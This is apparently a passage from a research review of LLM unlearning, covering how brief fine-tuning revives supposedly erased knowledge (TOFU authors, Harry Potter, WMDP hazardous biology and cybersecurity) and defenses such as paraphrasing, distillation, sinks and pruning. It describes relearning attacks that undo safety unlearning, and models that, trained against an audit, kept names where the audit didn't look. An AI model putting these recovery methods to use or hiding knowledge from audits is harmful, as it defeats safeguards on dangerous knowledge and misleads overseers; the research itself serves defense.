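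This comparison is useful for ranking the two methods, but it is weaker evidence of whether the knowledge had survived. The 40 questions come from the forget set, so training on them teaches the model some of the answers it was supposed to forget. If forget quality still covers all 200 questions, the change in those 40 alone could open a gap of up to 0.2 between the unlearned model and the retain model. A gap of 0.2 is enough for a clear failure on this split, even if the model recovered none of the other 160 answers. A retain model trained on the same 40 questions would be a fairer reference.

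Yoon and colleagues came closer to a clean test on the TOFU model. They made the model unlearn the ten authors using gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones on the forget set while preserving them on the retain set. They then fine-tuned the model on questions asking for the full names of authors in the retain set, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa from Taipei, and tested whether it could name the forgotten authors.

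Further training often restored unlearned text. After unlearning with gradient ascent, a few updates brought back names that the model had stopped producing, and after unlearning with SCRUB, the names came back completely. The relearning questions had nearly the same form as the test questions, which mattered a great deal. But they contained none of the forgotten names, and only an exact full name counted as a success, so guessing "Al-Kuwaiti" for an author born in Kuwait City would not have been enough. TOFU's retain model was trained on these same questions about the other authors, and they gave it no way to learn the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

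## Why further training brings back answers it never contained

Yoon and colleagues also trained TOFU's retain model on the questions about other authors for up to 47 steps, but it never produced a forgotten name. So the unlearned models that named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti after that training must have drawn on knowledge still in their weights. This doesn't explain why a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa of Taipei would bring that knowledge out.

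One possible explanation is that the new text revives words that the model has linked to the missing ones. Yoon and colleagues argue instead that unlearning mostly suppresses the sentence form of an answer, and that any text with the same form can undo this.

### Anthony and Mark

Hu and colleagues tested association with lists of names. They start from the fact that most unlearning objectives are averages over single tokens:

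L_u(x) = (1/|x|) · Σ ℓ_u(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Here x is a text of |x| tokens and ℓ_u is the unlearning loss for one token. Training on L_u makes each token less probable, but nothing in the formula specifically breaks the links between tokens. If a model has learned that "Mark" follows "Anthony", it may keep that link even as both names become rare in its output.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on lists of common English names until it could recite them. Some lists of male names served as the forget set, and in these the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared at random positions. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. For relearning, the researchers cut each list off at "Anthony", so the training text didn't contain "Mark" at all. They then gave the model 100 shuffled lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often it produced the pair:

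| Relearning steps | 1 repetition of the pair | 3 repetitions | 5 repetitions | 7 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The loss on "Mark" fell along with the loss on "Anthony", although nothing in the new training rewarded "Mark".

The experiment has no retain model, but the column for one repetition serves as a similar control. If "Mark" were just a natural guess after "Anthony", the model that had seen the pair once should have guessed it sometimes. The same column shows that relearning doesn't bring back everything a model once memorized, at least not within 17 steps.

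Hu and colleagues also tried other relearning texts:

| Relearning text | Recovery of the pair |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No relearning | 0% |

The paper concludes that related text works better than unrelated text. The gap between 20% and 9% supports this only weakly, because with 100 prompts it isn't far beyond what chance could produce. The Japanese result is more interesting because that text contained the cue word "Anthony" and still did no better than gibberish, so the cue word isn't enough by itself. The pair came back reliably only when the cue appeared in a familiar context.

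A test on another model, Zephyr-7B, gives better evidence that the subject of the training text matters. After unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the model got 24.67% of multiple-choice questions right, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning on relevant general knowledge in English raised this to 47.79%, and relevant text in German raised it to 43.76%. Gibberish left it at 25.05%. Similar wording can't explain the gain from German, since German prose has little wording in common with English quiz questions. But German text on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have been a better control than gibberish, because any real prose might help a damaged model recover.

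### BLUR and the filler text

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, turned this idea into a benchmark that grades relearning texts by their relevance to the forget set. For Harry Potter, the most relevant text describes Harry himself, the next covers wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant is 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum filler text. The benchmark has no relearning texts for TOFU because the team found it hard to grade relevance to TOFU's invented people.

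They made Llama-2-7b unlearn fan discussions and trivia about the series, then fine-tuned it on each text. The scores show how much of the original model's answers to 200 questions reappeared, measured by ROUGE-L:

| Unlearning method | Before relearning | Text about Harry | Text about magic | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
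| SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

SCRUB keeps a frozen copy of the original model and alternates between two kinds of training step:

forget step: minimize −KL(original ‖ new) on the forget set

retain step: minimize α · KL(original ‖ new) + γ · L_R on the retain set

The constants α and γ set the balance between the two retain terms. When the original model is nearly certain of a memorized token, the divergence is close to −log p for that token, so the forget step is practically gradient ascent.

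Yoon and colleagues found two problems with the table's apparent support for relevance. The texts differ in length, and BLUR trains for a set number of passes over each one, so longer texts get more updates. BLUR also measures recovery at one fixed point, although it rises and falls during training. On WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, training on the moderately relevant text led to more recovery than training on the most relevant one after two steps, but less by the end of the pass.

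Yoon and colleagues reran the comparison for gradient ascent and NPO. They trained on each text for the same number of updates (30 for Harry Potter), measured recovery after every update and kept the best score. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter, the filler restored the original answers about as well as the text about Harry did.

The best of 30 scores is partly luck, so it overstates a text's usual effect. But the same rule applied to every text, and the complaint about unequal training is clearly right.

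### Same question, different author

To test sentence form directly, Yoon and colleagues used the TOFU model that Maini and colleagues had published. From the questions about the ten authors to forget, they picked out those that ask for an author's full name. One begins "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City" and then gives a date of birth. They built two relearning sets:

| Set | Example question | Example answer |
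|---|---|---|
| Same author, different question | In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait. |
| Same question, different author | What is the full name of the author born in Taipei …? | The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa. |

They measured similarity in form by counting the single-character edits, d, needed to turn one text into the other:

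similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

"Harry" becomes "Barry" with one edit in five letters, so their similarity is 0.8. The same-question set averaged a similarity of 0.4513 to the test questions, and the same-author set averaged 0.2349. Counting letter edits is a crude measure of grammatical similarity, but two measures based on parts of speech and sentence structure also found the same-question set more similar.

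The same-question set restored more names than the same-author set after all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-author set restored none at any length of relearning. In one set of published figures, the same-question set restored 20% of the names after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47, while the same-author set stayed at zero. The rates come in tenths, so the test probably covers about ten names, and the drop from 80% to 70% would be one name. SCRUB made the names disappear earlier than the other methods did, but it was also the most vulnerable to relearning.

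The same-author set repeatedly includes the missing names, so it is not fully benign. Al-Kuwaiti's name appears next to Kuwait City, yet the model still couldn't give it when asked who was born there. This is evidence against a simple version of association, in which any mention of a related word brings back the memory.

The paper's term, "syntactic similarity", may be the wrong name for what matters. The same-question set shares the test's wording, but it also asks for the same kind of fact, since every question requires the model to get from a birthplace to a name. The researchers could have separated the two by asking for other authors' names in completely different words. If that also restored Al-Kuwaiti, the wording would matter less than they think.

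They ran a similar comparison on Harry Potter, using knowledge that Llama-2-7b had picked up in pretraining. After gradient ascent, they tested the model on ten trivia questions, such as the date of Harry's birthday. One relearning text summarized the main characters and directly or partly answered five of the ten questions, but it had little effect. The other contained similar questions about other fictional worlds, including one about Frodo Baggins's birthday, and had a strong effect.

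The scores after this trivia training were sometimes higher than the original model's, so they measure more than memory. GPT-4o graded how well each reply answered the question, and the base version of Llama 2 has no special training in answering questions, so some of the gain probably came from learning to give a neat reply. But facts about Frodo don't include Harry's birth date, so any correct date must have come from information already in the model.

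### What gradient ascent had suppressed

The answers in TOFU are repetitive. Al-Kuwaiti's begins "The full name of the fictitious author", repeats the birthplace and date from the question, and gives the name only after the word "is". Yoon and colleagues call the opening the template and the name the keyword, and they compare the average loss on each:

loss ratio = (loss on the template) / (loss on the keyword)

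The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the template's probability was falling faster than the name's. The paper attributes this to the fixed wording of the questions and answers, which concentrates the updates on the shared phrasing.

A model can stop giving a name that its weights still encode. Suppose the probability of the answer's first word falls to 0.1%, but the name keeps a 95% probability once the words before it are in place. The model will almost always start its answer another way and not reach the name, so its answers to ordinary questions will suggest that it has forgotten the name.

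To check this, the researchers added the template to the prompt and let the model continue from "is". It gave the correct name about 90% of the time. The test involved no further training, and the prompt revealed only a birthplace and a date that were already in the question. So relearning in this case probably only has to restore the habit of starting the answer in the usual way, rather than the name itself, and questions about other authors teach that habit.

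The same reasoning explains why refusals work badly. Models trained to say "I don't know", or trained with DPO to prefer such replies, stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO, but they recovered nearly all of the names within a few relearning steps.

There is independent evidence that unlearning damages sentence forms. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, made Llama 3.2 3B forget the Challenger disaster, including how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. They also asked questions of the same form about unrelated things, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters. Others reused a word from the forget set in a different context, such as the depth of Challenger Deep. These are the percentages of correct answers:

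| Questions | Before unlearning | After gradient difference | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same form, unrelated subject | 36 | 6 | 26 |
| Shared word, unrelated subject | 70 | 42 | 58 |
| General knowledge | 86 | 64 | 85 |

NPO barely affected general knowledge, but the model lost over a quarter of its correct answers to questions of the same form. Accuracy also fell somewhat on the questions that only shared a word, so unlearning seems to affect vocabulary as well as form.

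### Paraphrasing before unlearning

If a fixed template is the problem, the obvious remedy is to vary it. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the name questions in many styles, then discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to each other. One rewrite opens with the birth of a future author in Kuwait City and ends with "do you know who it was?" In their published examples, the answers keep their original wording.

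The rewriting lowered the forget set's similarity to the same-question relearning set from 0.4513 to 0.2241. Gradient ascent then needed fewer steps to suppress the names, and the loss ratio settled near 1. After 50 unlearning steps, relearning brought back no names. In the template test, the model still gave 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps, but none at later checkpoints. Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B, which costs much less to run, worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's.

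The relearning test was easier to pass than it looks because its questions still matched the old template, which the new forget set no longer used. An attacker who knew about the paraphrasing could write questions in the new styles. The template test doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence for the remedy.

Paraphrasing also reduced the damage to other knowledge, but not by enough. ROUGE-L on the authors the model was supposed to keep rose from 0.10 with the original questions to 0.41 with the paraphrased ones, barely above the 0.36 that the Llama 2 chat model scored before it was trained on any of the authors. So the model that resisted relearning had also lost most of its knowledge of the other 190 authors. That damage makes both models unfit for use, but it can't be the whole reason for the resistance, since the model unlearned without paraphrases was damaged even more and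 still produced the names after further training.

Peleg and colleagues also found that more varied training data helps. After training with NPO on an older set of questions, 96% of the Challenger facts could still be recovered by at least one question, compared with 12% after training on their own set, which includes paraphrases. With RMU, the method that scrambles hidden states, all the facts remained recoverable with either set. Their set also adds reversed questions and a more carefully chosen retain set, so the paraphrases may explain only part of the improvement.

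### Do the two explanations conflict?

They conflict less than Yoon and colleagues suggest. A small training step on a new text changes the loss on a forgotten answer by approximately

−η · (g_answer · g_text)

where η is the learning rate and each g is the gradient of the loss on that piece of text. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the text makes the forgotten answer more probable. Shared words can bring the gradients closer together, and so can a shared sentence form. Yoon and colleagues measured these gradients in their unlearned TOFU models and found that those of the same-question set were much closer to those of the forgotten answers than those of the same-author set were.

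Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) develop this idea further in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They propose that unlearning can make a model less likely to express a fact without changing the pattern of words it would use to express it. Training on new text can then bring the fact back if the text is strongly coupled to that pattern, meaning that training on one changes predictions for the other. They call this a candidate explanation and cite the names experiment as an example of recovery increasing with the strength of the coupling.

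Several results make more sense if both words and form matter. Neither the Japanese text nor the female names had much effect, and the first lacked the form while the second had something like the form but lacked the cue. In another experiment by Yoon and colleagues, Zephyr-7B unlearned scientific articles, including a passage on the enzyme ACE. It was then trained on sentences from that passage with the key terms replaced by nonsense, such as one saying that ACE was well known for its role in the "orbital shear cascade protocol". After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the real passage nearly as well as before unlearning. Training on nonsense written in the form of the test questions worked much less well.

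The researchers conclude that a relearning text has to resemble the unlearned text rather than the test. This fits Hu and colleagues' recovery of Hermione's name, in which excerpts from a novel restored answers to quiz questions. But the nonsense passage also kept the word "ACE" and many of the words around it, so it contained the cue as well as the form, much like the lists that stopped at "Anthony".

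How much each one matters probably depends on the forget set. TOFU's name questions are nearly identical, so form is bound to matter a lot there, but a novel has no such template. Hu and colleagues used a character summary to bring back verbatim text from *The Order of the Phoenix*, and the same summary later barely helped with Harry Potter trivia. Prose may be better at restoring prose, but the summary doesn't read much like Rowling's writing, and the names it shares with the recovered text presumably helped.

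Neither explanation accounts for the filler text. Yoon and colleagues point out that, by their measure, it resembles the Harry Potter questions about as much as the relevant texts do, scoring 0.18 against 0.19 for the text about Harry. But both scores are below the 0.23 of the TOFU set, which restored nothing. They show that none of these texts looked like the questions, and they are not evidence that the texts' form restored the answers.

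Some unlearning may be so shallow that almost any training undoes it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this in two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read the learned rules directly from the weights. They erased one rule, then trained the network only on the others. The erased rule came back in 46% of runs when they had erased it with gradient ascent, and in 83% when they had erased it by subtracting a learned change from the weights. The weights moved almost exactly back along the path that the erasure had taken, perhaps because the rules share features, so that repairing one also repairs others. When the researchers instead trained a new network without the rule, training on the other rules never produced it.

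These networks learn logical formulas, not English, and they were retrained on rules they had already learned. That hardly describes retraining Llama 2 on Lorem Ipsum. Huang and colleagues also limit their account to knowledge that a model gained in fine-tuning, like TOFU's fictional authors and the lists of names. It doesn't apply to knowledge from pretraining, so it leaves out the WHP model, whose knowledge of Harry Potter came from Llama 2's pretraining.

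## Whether the findings hold for other models and for methods built to resist relearning

Newer models also recover knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. In some tests they recover more than Llama 2 did, probably because those tests targeted knowledge from pretraining instead of facts added by fine-tuning.

### Relearning some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, worked mainly with Llama 3 8B. Their definition of removal starts from a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning should look no different. In symbols,

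I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, U(θ) is the unlearned model's weights, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

To estimate this, they collected facts that are independent of each other, such as the years of major 20th-century events. They made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help to guess the year of another, so the retraining can't teach the answers in the test. The retraining can therefore go on much longer than in the Harry Potter experiments, where the researchers had to cut the answers out of the relearning text.

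The other pretrained facts came from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They tried gradient difference, RMU (which scrambles hidden states) and training on wrong answers, at strengths that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. Their score is

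recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

For pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60% on questions with four choices. A model that knows nothing would score about 25%, which already counts as a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, which is still about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

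The fourth dataset, which pairs random names with random birth years, gave a different result. The researchers first had to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning, much as in TOFU. They initially reported that retraining recovered these facts too, but a reviewer's comment led them to a bug that had listed some names twice with different birthdays. In a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, they report that retraining recovered nothing once they had fixed the data, which suggests that unlearning had removed the birthdays.

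The test can detect hidden birthdays. When the researchers taught the model the birthdays through one set of layers and applied gradient ascent only to others, retraining brought them back. A commenter suggested that random birthdays are easy to erase because the model memorizes each one in isolation. Roger answered that the exact years of historical events seem just as isolated, and retraining recovered those years.

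This result comes from one dataset, but it adds to the evidence that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove than pretrained ones. Tests like TOFU may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is. The result doesn't show that unlearning generally works on fine-tuned facts, since relearning restored the names of TOFU's fictitious authors in Llama 2.

### When only relearning works

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested Yi-6B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, along with several Qwen models and Llama 3 8B. The task was to make the models forget scientific abstracts and computer code, in one request or in up to 100 in a row. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the models, usually on the forget set.

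These are the accuracies on the forget set, in percent, after 100 rounds of gradient ascent at two learning rates:

| Model | Before unlearning | Unlearned at 6 × 10⁻⁶ | Then relearned | Unlearned at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Then relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.4 | 0.4 | 76.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 0.5 | 79.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.4 | 1.5 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

Relearning restored all the unlearned information at the lower rate and almost none at the higher rate. But at the higher rate, the models also lost the information they were supposed to keep, and their accuracy on that data stayed below 5% even after relearning.

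The researchers also tried several kinds of recovery on one Yi-6B model, which had gone through 100 rounds at the lower rate:

| Recovery attempt on Yi-6B | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0.00% |
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.03% |
| A jailbreak prompt | 0.03% |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | 78.21% |

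The original model scored 78.90%. Someone who had tested this model only with prompts and rounding would have concluded that the material was gone.

The other attempts failed because the model was broken. In a nearly identical run with a slightly lower learning rate, Yi-6B's score fell from 39.6% to zero on grade-school math and to about 20% on five-choice commonsense questions, the same as guessing. Prompting couldn't recover facts because the model could no longer write. Rounding reverses only small changes to the weights, and 100 rounds of gradient ascent had presumably made larger ones.

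A large part of what the fine-tuning recovered was probably general language ability rather than memory of particular documents. Fine-tuning on an equal amount of unrelated text brought accuracy on the forget set back to 65.7%. Before unlearning, Yi-6B scored 65.5% on the data it was meant to keep, so a model may score about that much just by being good at predicting abstracts and code. Comparing against a model retrained without the forget set would have settled this, but none was included.

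TOFU has a retain model, which was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues used gradient ascent on Llama-3.2-1B until its model utility was zero and it couldn't produce a sentence. They then trained it for one pass on questions about the other authors only. Its extraction strength (how easily a model finishes a partial answer) rose from 0.033 to 0.392, while the retain model's stayed at 0.06 after the same training. The answers must have still been in the weights after gradient ascent.

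Adversarial prompts recover more information from models that still work after unlearning. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that such prompts recovered 73% to 84% of the targeted information on TOFU's 1% split after four newer unlearning methods, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. A test's failure to recover information therefore means little unless we know what state the model is in, and each kind of test can miss information that another finds.

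Xu and colleagues found one method whose effects seemed to last. It combines gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Accuracy on Yi-6B's forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after relearning. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the hedge is needed because they tested relearning only on half of the retain set, while in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the retained data also dropped by almost ten points.

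### Protecting the weights, or replacing them

If small weight changes bring knowledge back, one response is to prepare for them during unlearning. Sharpness-aware unlearning, which Chongyu Fan and others proposed in 2025, does this. Ordinary unlearning looks for weights θ at which the unlearning loss is low. The sharpness-aware version wants the loss to stay low at every nearby point too:

minimize over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_unlearn(θ + δ) + λ · L_R(θ)

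Here δ is a change to the weights, ρ is the largest change considered, and λ sets the weight of the retain loss. Each training step first searches for the small change that would most undo the forgetting, then adjusts the weights so that this change no longer undoes it. A few relearning steps should then restore less of the forgotten knowledge. But there is no guarantee for changes larger than ρ, which an attacker can make by continuing to train.

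Distillation discards the old weights and trains a fresh network, the student, to imitate the unlearned model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text, usually by minimizing the KL divergence between the two distributions. The student should not pick up knowledge that the unlearned model retains but never shows in its output. It will still learn whatever does show, such as the 19% probability that Microsoft's model gave "forehead" in the sentence about Harry's scar. Training a fresh model of Llama 2's quality could also take a large part of the compute used for pretraining, which unlearning was supposed to avoid repeating.

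The fresh network is essential. UNDIAL, an existing method, also trains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions, but it keeps the original weights. In the audit of TOFU models by Song and colleagues, the forgotten names were more readily available inside every UNDIAL model than inside the retain model. At the lowest learning rate used by Xu and colleagues, UNDIAL cut accuracy on the forget set to 46.5%, and relearning restored it to 79.5%.

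Song and colleagues trained models against their own audit by adding its measure of internal access to the unlearning objective. The audit scores improved, but the models recovered more of the forgotten knowledge under relearning than before. They had learned to keep the names where the audit didn't measure them. When the score wasn't used in training, models with more internal access relearned faster, although the score couldn't predict which facts would return.

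*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* tested relearning on Llama 2 by fine-tuning unlearned TOFU models on the forget set. Models unlearned with the paper's method, DareU, regained the answers more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training on refusals, though they didn't match retraining.

### Storing the books in parts that can be switched off

All of these methods start from a model in which the knowledge is already mixed up with everything else. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, change the original training instead. (Maini also led the work on TOFU.) They divide the neurons in each feed-forward layer into a shared backbone, which is active for all text, and a pool of "sinks". Each source of training data gets its own random selection of sinks. If h is the list of neuron activations and m_s is the mask for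 source s, the layer outputs

W(h ⊙ m_s)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The mask is 1 for the backbone and the source's own sinks, and 0 for all other sinks.

Nothing in the training specifies which facts belong in the sinks. The researchers attribute the separation to interference. Text from every source keeps changing the backbone, while each sink is active for only a small share of sources, so a fact that appears in one source is stored sooner in that source's sinks. Once the sinks predict the fact well, little error remains for the backbone to correct. Facts that many sources share end up in the backbone.

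For the Harry Potter test, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the seven novels and a large sample of web text, 3.8 billion tokens in all. They sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters by topic and treated the novels as one more source. They also trained a model of the same size on the web text alone, which provides the retain model that the Microsoft experiment lacked. This defines the forget set as the novels only, so anything about Harry in the web text is meant to be kept.

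With the novels' sinks off, the model did about as well as the retrained model at predicting the books' text and answering 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. An automated search for adversarial prompts extracted no more text from it than from the retrained model. Given the first words of the first novel, about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, the model wrote about a city council meeting with the sinks off and mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime with them on.

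The researchers then fine-tuned the model on part of the novels and measured its loss on other parts. The loss fell along nearly the same curve as the retrained model's, so its gains came from new learning. By contrast, fine-tuning a standard model unlearned with NPO reversed the forgetting within 10 steps.

Switching off a mask is still suppression by this report's definition, because the sinks remain in the file and anyone with the weights could turn them back on. To remove the books from a model with public weights, the owner would have to set the sink neurons to zero permanently. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option, but their experiments switch off the mask instead.

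Permanent deletion may also be hard to repeat many times. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, each with 100 sinks from a pool of 8,000. Two articles share 1.25 sinks on average, so deleting one hardly affects another. But about 75,000 articles share each sink, and deleting 80 articles by zeroing their sinks would zero about 63% of the pool.

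On Wikipedia, turning off an article's sinks removed facts found only in that article and kept facts that other articles also contain, with about the same results as retraining. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

This approach can't be applied to Llama 2, because the sources have to be defined before pretraining. There is also no switch for a request that cuts across sources, such as one to forget a person mentioned in a thousand articles. The models tested are small and contain little knowledge of Harry Potter compared with Llama 2. But this is the only approach covered here that has matched a retrained model in a relearning test on the novels.

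### How long forgetting lasts

Chen and colleagues also propose a defense, which deletes weights instead of adjusting them. It looks for weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. For the weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, the importance for forgetting is

F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(forget) / (x_j(retain) + ε)

where x_j measures how active input j is on each set and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), sets about 3% of the feed-forward weights to zero, favoring those with high scores. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. If that input is silent on the retain set, training on retained text can't move the weight back. The protection weakens when the attacker also has forgotten text, which makes the input active again.

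In August 2026 they published relearning tests on Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's 10% split, and the results depended strongly on the training settings. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, almost none of the unlearned material came back in any model. At 10⁻⁴, training damaged all of the models, including the retain model. Plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer than the usual AdamW, recovered nothing. A method can look robust in such a setting only because the attack fails against every method. They therefore kept only the settings in which at least one method's extraction strength rose by at least 0.10. FRP leaked the least in all eight of these.

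The choice of text had a large effect. An RMU model scored 0.039 after one pass over the retained questions, 0.038 after one pass over the forgotten questions, and 0.461 after one pass over both together. The researchers conclude that access to the forgotten examples makes an attack strong, but those examples alone did nothing here. Some of the difference may come from the number of updates, since the combined set is ten times as large as the forget set and so gives about ten times as many.

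Training for longer on the combined set gave these extraction strengths:

| Passes over the data | Retain model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The knowledge eventually returns with every method. By the last row, after ten passes, the retain model has also learned many of the answers from scratch. Subtracting its score leaves an excess of 0.63 for RMU, 0.46 for NPO and 0.39 for FRP. FRP's excess was only 0.05 after one pass, so it slows the recovery a lot. After ten passes, though, the FRP model still scores far above the retain model, which started with no knowledge of the authors.

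RMU started with the lowest score, below even the retain model's, and recovered fastest. A very low score right after unlearning is therefore no sign that the forgetting will last.

FRP resists relearning but leaves the model much less useful. Its model utility before relearning was 0.405, compared with 0.593 for the retain model. The researchers also checked FRP on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using MUSE's news articles and relearning on retained text. There, its advantage over earlier pruning nearly disappeared. Extraction strength rose by 0.067 for FRP and by 0.072 for an older pruning method, which had kept more of the model's other knowledge.

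### What may not carry over from Llama 2

Chen and colleagues used RMU to unlearn WMDP's cybersecurity material in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Training on retained text then restored about 70% of the lost accuracy. So recovery isn't limited to small models, but none of these relearning experiments used a model close in size to the largest current ones.

A more capable model can also work out a fact it no longer recalls. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, studied this with Harry Potter facts in Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur is the father of both. They treat each such chain of facts as a path P, and measure its strength by its weakest link:

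C(P) = min over facts t in P of u(t)

Here u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t. The target counts as forgotten only if the model's confidence in it, and the strength of every path to it, fall below a threshold. Unlearning all the supporting facts would do unnecessary damage, so the method looks for the cheapest set that breaks every path. If the model is 95% sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 80% sure that he is Ginny's, it unlearns the second fact. (The percentages are invented.)

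This goal goes beyond removal, because a retain model that was never trained on the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings would still deduce it if its training data identified their parents. Preventing such deductions probably matters when the request concerns a private medical detail, but a publisher who wants a novel's text removed has little reason to care whether a model can deduce how the characters are related.

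Both Llama 2 experiments also started with an existing forget set. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) start instead from a request to stop reproducing a song or book, and ask which training text to use as the forget set. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, has 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. The model should stop reciting the work but still answer questions about it, such as where the Dursleys make Harry sleep.

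Finding the text is difficult because popular works are copied into many documents. In one training corpus, matches of at least 25 words covered 56% of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and these matches came from at least 147 documents. Copies of the lyrics also appear in a Python file and a sandwich review. Parts of a work can even be in the corpus before the work exists, as with a recent song by The Weeknd that quotes a poem from 1910.

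The researchers searched for text related to 50 songs and books requested for removal, then applied SimNPO to six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With a standard keyword search of pretraining data, the number of passages the models could recite fell on average by 21% for the works requested for removal and by 23% for those meant to be kept. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number fell by 29% and 51%, respectively.

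The searched data came from the training mix of OLMo 3, a fully open model, so the search covered the right corpus for that model. This didn't reliably help, as the reduction for requested works was 43% in the 32-billion-parameter version but 1% in the 7-billion-parameter version.

Jha and colleagues then gave the unlearning algorithm the exact passages on which they would test the model, much as TOFU's forget set contains the test questions. The algorithm suppressed those passages almost completely, but even with this information, it also suppressed passages from other works and weakened some models' general abilities.
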